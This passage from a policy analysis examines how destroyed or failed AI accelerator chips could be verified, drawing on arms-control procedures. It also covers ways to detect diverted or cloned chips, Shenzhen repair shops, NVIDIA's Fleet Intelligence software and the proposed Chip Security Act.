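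An owner abroad could exploit this by declaring a working GPU defective, receiving a replacement without a new licence, and keeping both. Suppose the illustrative cluster were abroad, the vendor used RPL to replace all 5,000 chips removed each year, the owner chose destruction for half of them, and one in ten of the chips reported as destroyed were still intact. Then 250 chips a year would escape destruction. Extending the existing certification rule to AI chips would be a small legal change, but it would help only if the certificate contained evidence that someone could check.

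### How arms-control treaties destroy missiles

Governments that had good reason to distrust each other have worked out detailed procedures for supervised destruction. The START I treaty of 1991 limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and the Soviet Union. Its *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* covers missiles for mobile launchers as follows:

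1. Before inspectors arrive, the owner removes the warhead-carrying reentry vehicles. It may also take out the guidance electronics.
2. The inspectors confirm the type and number of the missiles, then read each missile's unique identifier together with the owner's representatives.
3. The inspectors watch the destruction. The owner burns or blows up any stages that still contain solid fuel. It crushes, flattens, cuts in two or blows up the remaining motor cases.
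4. The leader of the inspection team and a representative of the owner confirm in a written report that the inspection is complete.
5. Only then does the missile stop counting towards the treaty's limits.

The last step is the same counting rule that MIRI's draft applies to broken chips and that START I applied to missile silos. Under START I, a silo being destroyed counted as containing a deployed missile until the owner had destroyed the silo to the required depth. The site then had to stay visible to satellites for 90 days.

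When an owner cut up a road-mobile launcher, many of the cuts had to be away from assembly joints, so that nobody could simply bolt the pieces together again. Similarly, an accelerator has to be cut through the silicon. Unplugging the module or sawing through the board would be like taking the launcher apart at a joint, because the die could go onto another board.

The owner's right to remove sensitive equipment before inspectors enter is also useful. A data-centre operator could take out storage drives but would have to leave the die, because it is the part to be destroyed.

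Under New START, the later treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors did not have to watch every destruction. *New START ABA*, an article-by-article analysis from 2010, explains that a missile counted as eliminated once it was inoperable and could no longer serve as a strategic weapon. An owner that removed a missile's solid fuel without destroying the first-stage motor case also had to cut, pierce or crush the case. Inspectors could examine the remains for 30 days after the owner reported that the elimination was complete. An owner could also collect the cases from several missiles and have them inspected together.

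Inspecting the remains of chips in batches, as is done with missile cases, would save a lot of travel. But missile cases are large and easy to count, while a tray of crushed silicon could contain fragments of anything. Inspectors could visit once a month, but they would still have to identify the chips before the owner crushed them.

### What the certificate would have to contain

Existing disposal certificates and treaty reports suggest what a record of an accelerator's destruction should include. The right-hand column gives the deception or mistake that each item should prevent.

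| Item | Contents | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Fused number of every die, device identity key, module serial number, register entry | A lot number covers a box with the wrong chips in it |
| Identity check | Method, result, time and name of the inspector | Someone moves a working chip's label to a scrap board |
| Custody | Each holder since removal, with seal numbers and any gaps | Someone swaps the chip on the way |
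| Method | What the machine did to the die and memory, and where | The owner shreds the board and keeps the die |
| Continuous view | Video or an eyewitness from the identity check to the last cut | Someone swaps the chip at the shredder |
| Remains | Photographs, number of dies, storage place and release date | Nobody can check the claim afterwards |
| Salvaged parts | A list, and who gave permission | A "heat sink" leaves with a die attached |
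| Signatures | Inspector, owner and operator of the machine, each stating what they saw | A receipt for possession passes as proof of destruction |

The certificate should use the word "destroyed" only for a die that can no longer compute. If a contractor has only wiped the chip, taken possession of it or promised to scrap it, the document needs a different title.

The identity check takes a few minutes for a chip that can still sign. For a dead chip, the inspector has to read the fused number. With a two-die chip such as the B200, the inspector should check both numbers and see both dies destroyed.

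The hardest case is a chip whose fused number is unreadable. If its custody record is unbroken since the last good identification, the inspector can rely on that record and note this on the certificate. If the record has a gap, the inspector can certify only that an H100 was destroyed, not which one. The missing chip should then stay in the owner's total, listed as lost. Otherwise an owner could hide a working chip by getting a certificate for a scrap GPU shredded in its place.

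The workload looks manageable. In the illustrative cluster, 1,000 chips leave permanently each year, or about 83 a month. If all of them were shredded and each check took five minutes, an inspector would need about seven hours a month to identify them, plus time for the destruction itself. Some of the 1,000 will instead go to new owners, who add them to their own totals. Checking a random sample of the rest would take less time, but it would mean accepting some certificates on the owner's word.

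The owner can take the chip off its books and erase its data at any time, but the other steps must happen in a fixed order. The identity key must stay in place until the inspector has finished the identity check. The owner then destroys the chip while the inspector watches, the three parties sign, and the register lowers the owner's total. Finally, the manufacturer permanently revokes the device certificate.

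The register should keep the chip's public key after the chip is destroyed. If a signature made after the date of destruction verifies against that key, either the certificate of destruction is false or somebody has copied the private key.

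## Noticing a chip that runs again elsewhere

Suppose an owner reports in May that an H100 has failed, and in July a device on another continent signs a nonce with that chip's key. This is a reappearance, meaning that a chip recorded in the register as failed, retired or destroyed is found running. The signature doesn't show how this happened, and the owner who reported the failure may have done nothing wrong.

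### What can cause a reappearance

The most common explanation is probably that the register is out of date because someone recorded the wrong chip, or put a repaired one back without re-enrolling it. In both cases, the chip is where its owner thinks it is.

The real chip may also be running again elsewhere. The owner may have lied about the failure, or may have honestly sold a dead module as scrap to a recycler, and a workshop may then have replaced its burnt power circuit. In the second case, the failure report was true when the owner signed it, and the mistake was to let the die go without destroying it or recording who took it.

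Finally, someone may have copied the chip's key. The device that answers is then not the chip in the register and may not even be an accelerator, since an ordinary computer can sign with a stolen key. A copied key adds no computing power by itself, but it can hide where the real chip is.

| Cause | What an inspector finds at the old site | What the inspector finds where the signature came from |
|---|---|---|
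| Stale entry | The chip, running | Usually the same site and the same chip |
| Real chip back at work | An empty slot or a different unit | A die with the right fused number |
| Copied key | The original, its remains or nothing | A device with the wrong fused number, or no accelerator |

### Five ways to detect one

| Method | What triggers it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Status lookup | A chip attests to someone who consults the register | Chips that never attest |
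| Matching registers | Two keepers compare their lists | Chips that are on only one list |
| Distant sightings | One key answers in two places within a short time | Copies that stay silent or stay near the original |
| Renewed secret | A device presents a value that the verifier has already replaced | Originals that never make contact again |
| Random comparison | Two sightings of one key reach the same organisation | Sites outside the scheme |

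The simplest method is a status lookup, in which the verifier looks up a chip's device identity key in the register before accepting its attestation. This can expose all three causes, because one valid signature is enough to contradict an entry. But someone has to request a report from the chip, and a buyer who runs it with confidential computing switched off may never need one. The verifier also has to check the register itself, because the manufacturer's certificate service may still list a failed chip's certificate as good. Warranty claims, resales and enrolment in monitoring software could also prompt lookups.

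Comparing registers doesn't require contact with the chip. Suppose one register covers clusters in the United States and another covers clusters in the Gulf, and their keepers compare device identity keys once a month. Any key listed as "destroyed" in one register and "in service" in the other needs an explanation. The keepers can exchange hashes of the keys instead of the lists, because a public key, unlike a fused number, has far too many possible values to guess. Each keeper could still check the other's hashes for keys it already knows.

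The two registers need a shared identifier, and board serial numbers are a risky choice. The release notes for NVIDIA's monitoring software, *Fleet Intelligence*, list a bug, since fixed, that gave GPUs in GB200 systems duplicate serial numbers. Two registers that relied on this software could have wrongly shown one GPU in two countries.

#### One key in two distant places

If a key is used in Singapore at 10:00 and in Frankfurt at 13:00, the same chip cannot have been in both places, because the flight alone takes about 13 hours. Banks use the same reasoning to spot copied payment cards.

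The verifier needs locations that the owner can't invent. An internet address isn't enough, because an owner can route traffic through another country. The location check that Erich Grunewald described relies instead on how quickly the chip replies to a server at a known place, or landmark. If the round trip takes *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the chip's distance from the landmark is at most

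*d* = *v* × *t* / 2

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km. If the landmark is in Singapore, that rules out mainland China. A reply within 30 milliseconds only puts the chip within 3,000 km, which includes Shenzhen. Network detours and the time the chip needs to sign add to the delay, so in practice the limit is looser. An owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. (A cautious verifier would allow for radio links, whose signals travel about one and a half times as fast as those in fibre.)

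The delay also helps the verifier recognise relays. A single chip can answer through two network addresses and so appear to be in Singapore and Frankfurt at once. But a reply that travels from Frankfurt to a landmark in Singapore arrives late. If landmarks in both cities receive replies within 10 milliseconds during the same hour, two devices must have the key.

#### A secret that changes at every contact

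Research on cloned RFID tags, the radio labels in access cards and shop goods, offers a check that doesn't need locations. The verifier gives the tag a new random value at every contact and remembers which value it gave last. For a chip, this would work as follows:

1. At its latest contact, the chip receives value 7 (the seventh in the series) and stores it.
2. Someone copies the chip's key and value 7 to another device.
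3. The copy contacts the verifier first, presents value 7 and receives value 8.
4. The original makes contact and presents value 7. The verifier expects value 8, so it raises an alarm.

If the original had made contact first, the copy would have caused the same alarm. The alarm therefore shows that two devices have the key, but not which one is genuine.

A counter that the chip increases with every signed report works similarly but is weaker, because anyone with the key can sign any number, whereas the next secret value has to come from the verifier.

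The renewed secret reveals a copy only if the original and the copy both contact the same verifier, or verifiers that share their records. If the original is dead, the copy's secret stays current. But a dead original should have a failure entry, which a status lookup would find. The lookup therefore covers copies of chips that the register lists as out of use, and the renewed secret covers copies of chips still in service.

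A legitimate chip can also lack the expected value, for example if the connection drops before it stores the new one or if a repair clears its memory. The chip would also need protected internal memory that keeps its contents without power, because the owner could copy a value stored on their own server.

#### Comparing sightings at random

The other methods work best when one party can see all the reports. *Distributed Detection of Node Replication Attacks in Sensor Networks* (Parno, Perrig and Gligor, 2005) describes a way to find copies without relying on a central party. The sensors were cheap and easy to open, so an attacker could capture one, copy its keys and plant copies of it elsewhere. In the scheme, each sensor signs a statement of its location, and its neighbours forward the statement to sensors chosen at random. A sensor that receives statements placing one identity in two locations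 has proof of a copy and circulates both statements. The network then stops trusting that identity, including the original sensor. Applied to GPUs, this would mean no longer trusting an expensive chip because someone had copied its keys.

Suppose 400 data-centre operators, in countries that refuse to share a central register, agree to send each sighting of a chip to 20 of the 400, picked at random. If the same key appears at two sites, there is about a 65% chance that some operator receives both sightings, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday. With 40 recipients per sighting, the chance is about 99%, although each operator sees only a tenth of all sightings. A dishonest operator could send its sightings only to operators it colludes with, so recipients would have to be chosen using something outside its control, such as a public random number.

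None of the five methods can distinguish an original from a copy, because both produce valid signatures. An inspector can tell them apart by reading the fused number. The verifier might be able to do so remotely using a fingerprint it stored earlier, if fingerprints turn out to be stable over a chip's life.

### Coverage sets the limit

These methods only help if the chip ends up somewhere that uses them. Suppose that 30% of the sites where a diverted chip might go consult the register. At those sites each contact, such as an attestation request or a warranty claim, has a 50% chance of leading to a lookup. The chip makes five contacts. The chance of detection is

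0.3 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 29%

The part in brackets is about 97%, so a chip at a participating site is very likely to be found. A chip at any other site has no chance of being found, so more contacts can't raise the total above 30%.

A chip usually stays in one data centre, so its five contacts succeed or fail largely together. Treating them as independent, each with a 15% chance of detection (30% times 50%), would put the overall chance of detection at 56%. That is too high because it assumes that the chip moves to a new random site before every contact.

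| Sites that check | One chip, 1 contact | One chip, 5 contacts | One chip, 10 contacts | At least one of ten scattered chips, 5 contacts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 64% |
| 30% | 15% | 29% | 30% | 97% |
| 60% | 30% | 58% | 60% | Over 99% |
| 90% | 45% | 87% | 90% | Over 99% |

The last column applies to an owner who sells ten chips to ten buyers at independently chosen sites. At 30% coverage, the chance of detecting at least one chip is 97%, and a detection would give inspectors a reason to examine the owner's other failure reports. If all ten chips go to one site and attest together in the same five contacts, the chance falls back to 29%. It is still only 30% if each chip makes its own contacts, because detection depends on whether that one site checks.

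A seller would also have a practical reason to prefer one buyer. Training a large model requires many chips in the same place, so the diversions that matter most are likely to be those that send many chips to one site.

The calculation also assumes that chips go to random sites. A seller who knows which sites check will avoid them, and the chance of detection could then be close to zero even if average coverage is 30%. Adding another hundred reputable cloud providers would do little to raise that chance. Coverage has to increase among the resellers, repair shops and data centres that would plausibly receive a diverted chip.

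### Repair shops in Shenzhen

Some of those places already repair accelerators that the manufacturer can't legally service. A July 2025 Reuters story, published by BNN Bloomberg as *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, describes about a dozen small companies that repair advanced NVIDIA chips in China. The estimate comes from two of these companies, both in Shenzhen, which say they mostly work on H100s. The United States banned exports of the H100 to China in September 2022, before NVIDIA launched it.

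One of the two firms told Reuters that it repairs up to 500 AI chips a month. It tests repairs in a room with space for 256 servers, under conditions like those in a customer's data centre. The other said it can repair up to 200 a month. If both worked at full capacity all year, they would carry out 8,400 repairs, but on fewer than 8,400 different chips if some came back more than once.

The story doesn't show that any of these chips had been declared failed before reaching China. Smugglers may have brought them in as new, working units that broke later. People in the industry told Reuters that some H100s and A100s in China had been running around the clock for years, which would be enough to explain the demand.

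The repair trade makes it harder to accept that a dead chip is permanently gone. Firms in Shenzhen diagnose and repair circuit boards and GPU memory and replace broken parts. One charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan per GPU, or about $1,400 to $2,800. MIRI's draft treaty implies a price of about $31,000 for an H100 in 2025, so a repair would cost 5% to 9% of that. At those prices, a buyer could afford to collect dead H100s even if many of them were beyond repair.

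The repair firms' orders suggest that using restricted chips without NVIDIA's support is practical, at least for older models. NVIDIA disputes this, and told Reuters that using restricted products without its approved hardware, software and support was a "nonstarter", both technically and economically. The firms' customers have no warranty claim and no obvious reason to send an attestation report to an American verifier. A register could therefore cover every licensed data centre in the world and still receive no sightings of chips from these workshops.

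### A thousand candidates and three real cases

Stale entries create the opposite problem. If a register covers a million running chips and 0.1% of them have an uncorrected failure entry, lookups will produce 1,000 apparent reappearances when those chips attest.

This number is plausible. In the illustrative cluster, 50 of the 100,000 chips are wrongly recorded each year, so if nobody corrected the records, they would be wrong for 0.1% of the chips after two years.

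If someone had also diverted ten chips to scattered sites, the lookups, with a 29% chance of detecting each, would find about three. An investigator would then have 1,003 candidates, 99.7% of them clerical errors. The lookups would find nearly all of the errors because honest owners' chips are more likely than diverted ones to be at sites that check.

Sending an inspector to every candidate would be a poor use of time. The investigator could sort them first:

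1. If the chip is at its old owner's declared site, ask the owner to correct the entry. Whatever the explanation, the chip is visible and counts towards the right total.
2. If the vendor signed for the chip and later sold it, look for the missing transfer.
3. If the chip is somewhere else and nobody has recorded a transfer, send an inspector to read its fused number.

If the first two steps explained 95% of the stale entries, 50 errors and three real cases would remain, which is a manageable number of visits. The 95% is an assumption worth testing in a trial before anyone relies on the register to make accusations.

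If the register tolerates mistakes, an owner could leave many stale entries uncorrected to make a real diversion harder to spot. The register's rules should therefore set a deadline for corrections and require a record of how often each owner misses it. They should also require the original contradiction to stay on file after a correction, so that an unusual number from one owner can be noticed.

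### NVIDIA's fleet software

NVIDIA already has software that could provide some of the missing coverage. In May 2026 it made Fleet Intelligence, a service for monitoring data-centre GPUs, generally available (NVIDIA, 2026). The operator installs a software agent on each server, and the agent sends data about the GPUs to NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code and says that the agent only reads data and doesn't change the server's configuration.

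The service is meant for finding faults and idle capacity, but it keeps some of the records that a register would need. NVIDIA's *Get inventory report* describes a list that includes each server's original enrolment time, which re-enrolment does not change, and the time of any removal. The operator can download a digitally signed copy. According to the release notes, the operator can also have the service automatically remove servers after a set period offline. The service keeps an audit trail of these removals, and the removed servers still appear in inventory reports.

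However, these records mostly follow servers. The report gives enrolment and removal times for a server, so a GPU's old dates don't follow it to another server. The removal time also doesn't show whether a person removed the server or the software did so after the server stopped reporting for a period. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives a default retention period of 365 days, so if a chip disappeared and came back 13 months later, little of its history might be left for comparison.

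NVIDIA's signature shows that its service produced the report, but the data come from an agent on the owner's server. Attestation would make the data more reliable. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software supports attestation only for Blackwell (the generation that includes the B200) and its successor, Vera Rubin. An outsider checking an H100 would have to rely on what the owner's server reported.

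The software estimates locations from the delay between a GPU and NVIDIA's servers. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which cites Reuters, these estimates are about as accurate as locating a device by its internet address. That may be enough to identify a country, but it won't show which of two neighbouring data centres the chip is in. NVIDIA's release notes list location fields without explaining how the service fills them in.

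If two customers enrolled the same GPU, NVIDIA would receive data about it from both. It could then search for keys or serial numbers that had moved between customers without a recorded sale. The release notes up to version 1.9 don't mention such a search. It would probably take little work, less than most other ways of finding enrolled chips that reappear.

Coverage was still modest in late 2026. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* gives NVIDIA's figure of more than 100,000 GPUs, about the size of the illustrative cluster alone. Enrolment was voluntary at first. Jacobs concluded in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software was unlikely to work as an anti-smuggling control because operators could decline to use it.

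NVIDIA has since made the software compulsory for some customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies in the region must enrol if they want to become official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced a broader requirement for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. They will have to use the software to show US auditors which chips they have and where. NVIDIA also plans to inspect equipment in person after delivery. TecnoAndroid notes that NVIDIA gave no timetable and didn't explain how it would check locations during an audit.

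The new requirement should reveal when chips go missing from a neocloud that has enrolled them. It will be less useful for finding the chips afterwards, because the next owner has no reason to install the agent.

### The Chip Security Act

A US law could require checks from companies that would not volunteer them. The Chip Security Act has sponsors from both parties in the House of Representatives, including Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster. It covers advanced data-centre chips exported from the United States, re-exported, or transferred within a foreign country.

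In June 2026 Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding a version of the Act to the annual defence bill. It would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone illegally to a restricted destination. The mechanism could be any of these:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
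- periodic statements by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that the Secretary considers reliable, confirming that it can account for all the chips
- location checks based on replies to a trusted landmark server
- another method, or a combination, that the Secretary finds convincing

(The amendment calls the company statements "attestations", but they are unrelated to the signed reports that chips produce.)

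An earlier version of the bill was stricter. In August 2025, an amendment published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would have required a mechanism that permitted location verification for every covered chip. The bill no longer made location tracking compulsory when the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea (2026).

The Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The Senate's version of the defence bill already included it in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The journalist Maggie Eastland then reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the final package. Her sources said the negotiators had made few changes. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed the defence bill every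 year for half a century.

#### What the Act would add

A location check shows a verifier that a chip is running and that it is within a certain distance of a landmark. If the register lists the chip as failed, the verifier learns that it is running again and roughly where. But the check only works if the chip responds, so it can't find a chip whose buyer never connects it to a landmark.

Under Huizenga's amendment, the Commerce Department's rule could require companies to report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone astray, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This is the closest the amendment comes to a "silent" status, but it doesn't specify what evidence is enough when the chip itself has failed. If a million exported chips had the same removal rate as the illustrative cluster, removals would total 50,000 a year. Without a rule for failures,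 the department could receive about 137 reports a day, most of them about chips broken or under repair.

Audits could find that a chip is missing, but not where it went. Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits are only "periodic". Rehman argues that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because an owner with enough warning can move incriminating equipment off the site. An owner whose chips are missing would instead use the time to bring equipment in, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did with their replica servers. The wording allows surprise audits, so the Commerce Department could still require them.

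The company statements are the only option whose description mentions repair and disposal. The company has to certify that it maintains secure control of both, but for repair this applies only to work that the company or its subsidiaries carry out or directly supervise, so it would not cover unsupervised repairs by an outside workshop. The statement also comes from the party that controls the chips, so it has the same weakness as an owner's failure report unless someone checks a sample.

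Commerce could also keep a record of every exported chip with its location and current end user. Rehman thinks this should be compulsory. That seems right for detecting reappearances, since a later sighting is informative only when compared with an earlier entry. The amendment doesn't mention a field for the chip's status. Without one, an official who found a chip in an unexpected country couldn't tell from the record whether someone had declared it dead.

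The Act's requirements wouldn't apply to chips inside the United States, so a false failure report from an American cluster would create no record under it. Whoever smuggled the chip out would also be unlikely to fit it with a security mechanism first.

Timing also limits the Act's effect. Rehman notes that the deadline for the first mechanisms was 180 days in the original bill and is now a year. Stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the law takes effect, and the amendment would let the Secretary decide not to require them at all.

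#### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". He has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to a request to confirm his account.

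Fleet Intelligence is better evidence. It already estimates locations for customers who install it, which shows that tracking is feasible when the owner cooperates. It is less clear whether tracking works against an owner who doesn't cooperate, because that owner could use copied keys and decoys, which Tee and Happel designed their fingerprints to counter. "Untested" still seems fair for that case.

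NVIDIA also disputes that the problem is large. In October 2026 it told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found so far was insignificant next to the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The known cases vary too much to settle this. In the Super Micro case, US prosecutors allege that servers worth at least $510 million went to China within a few weeks. Yet an investigation by the non-profit C4ADS, cited by Tom's Hardware, identified only $13.4 million worth of GPUs moving along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. It also linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for suspected diversion, which denies wrongdoing. The total of detected cases is not a measure of undetected diversion, and better coverage would help to show whether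 NVIDIA is right.

Cost appears to be a weaker objection to location checks. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found in September 2026 that these checks were the cheapest of the permitted options. A company could still propose audits or statements instead.

Some buyers may worry that a tracking mechanism will lead to a remote off switch. Huizenga's amendment states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, a mechanism that restricts where a chip works, or hardware changes for location verification. This makes the proposal easier for customers to accept, but an official who located a diverted chip couldn't stop it from running.

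Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which an advanced chip would have to verify a licence before it could connect. This could largely remove the coverage limit for new chips, because even a buyer who wanted to avoid the register would need the chip to make contact. The licensing authority could refuse a chip listed in the register as failed or destroyed until someone explained the entry. But chips already in use, including the H100s in the Shenzhen workshops, have no such licence check.
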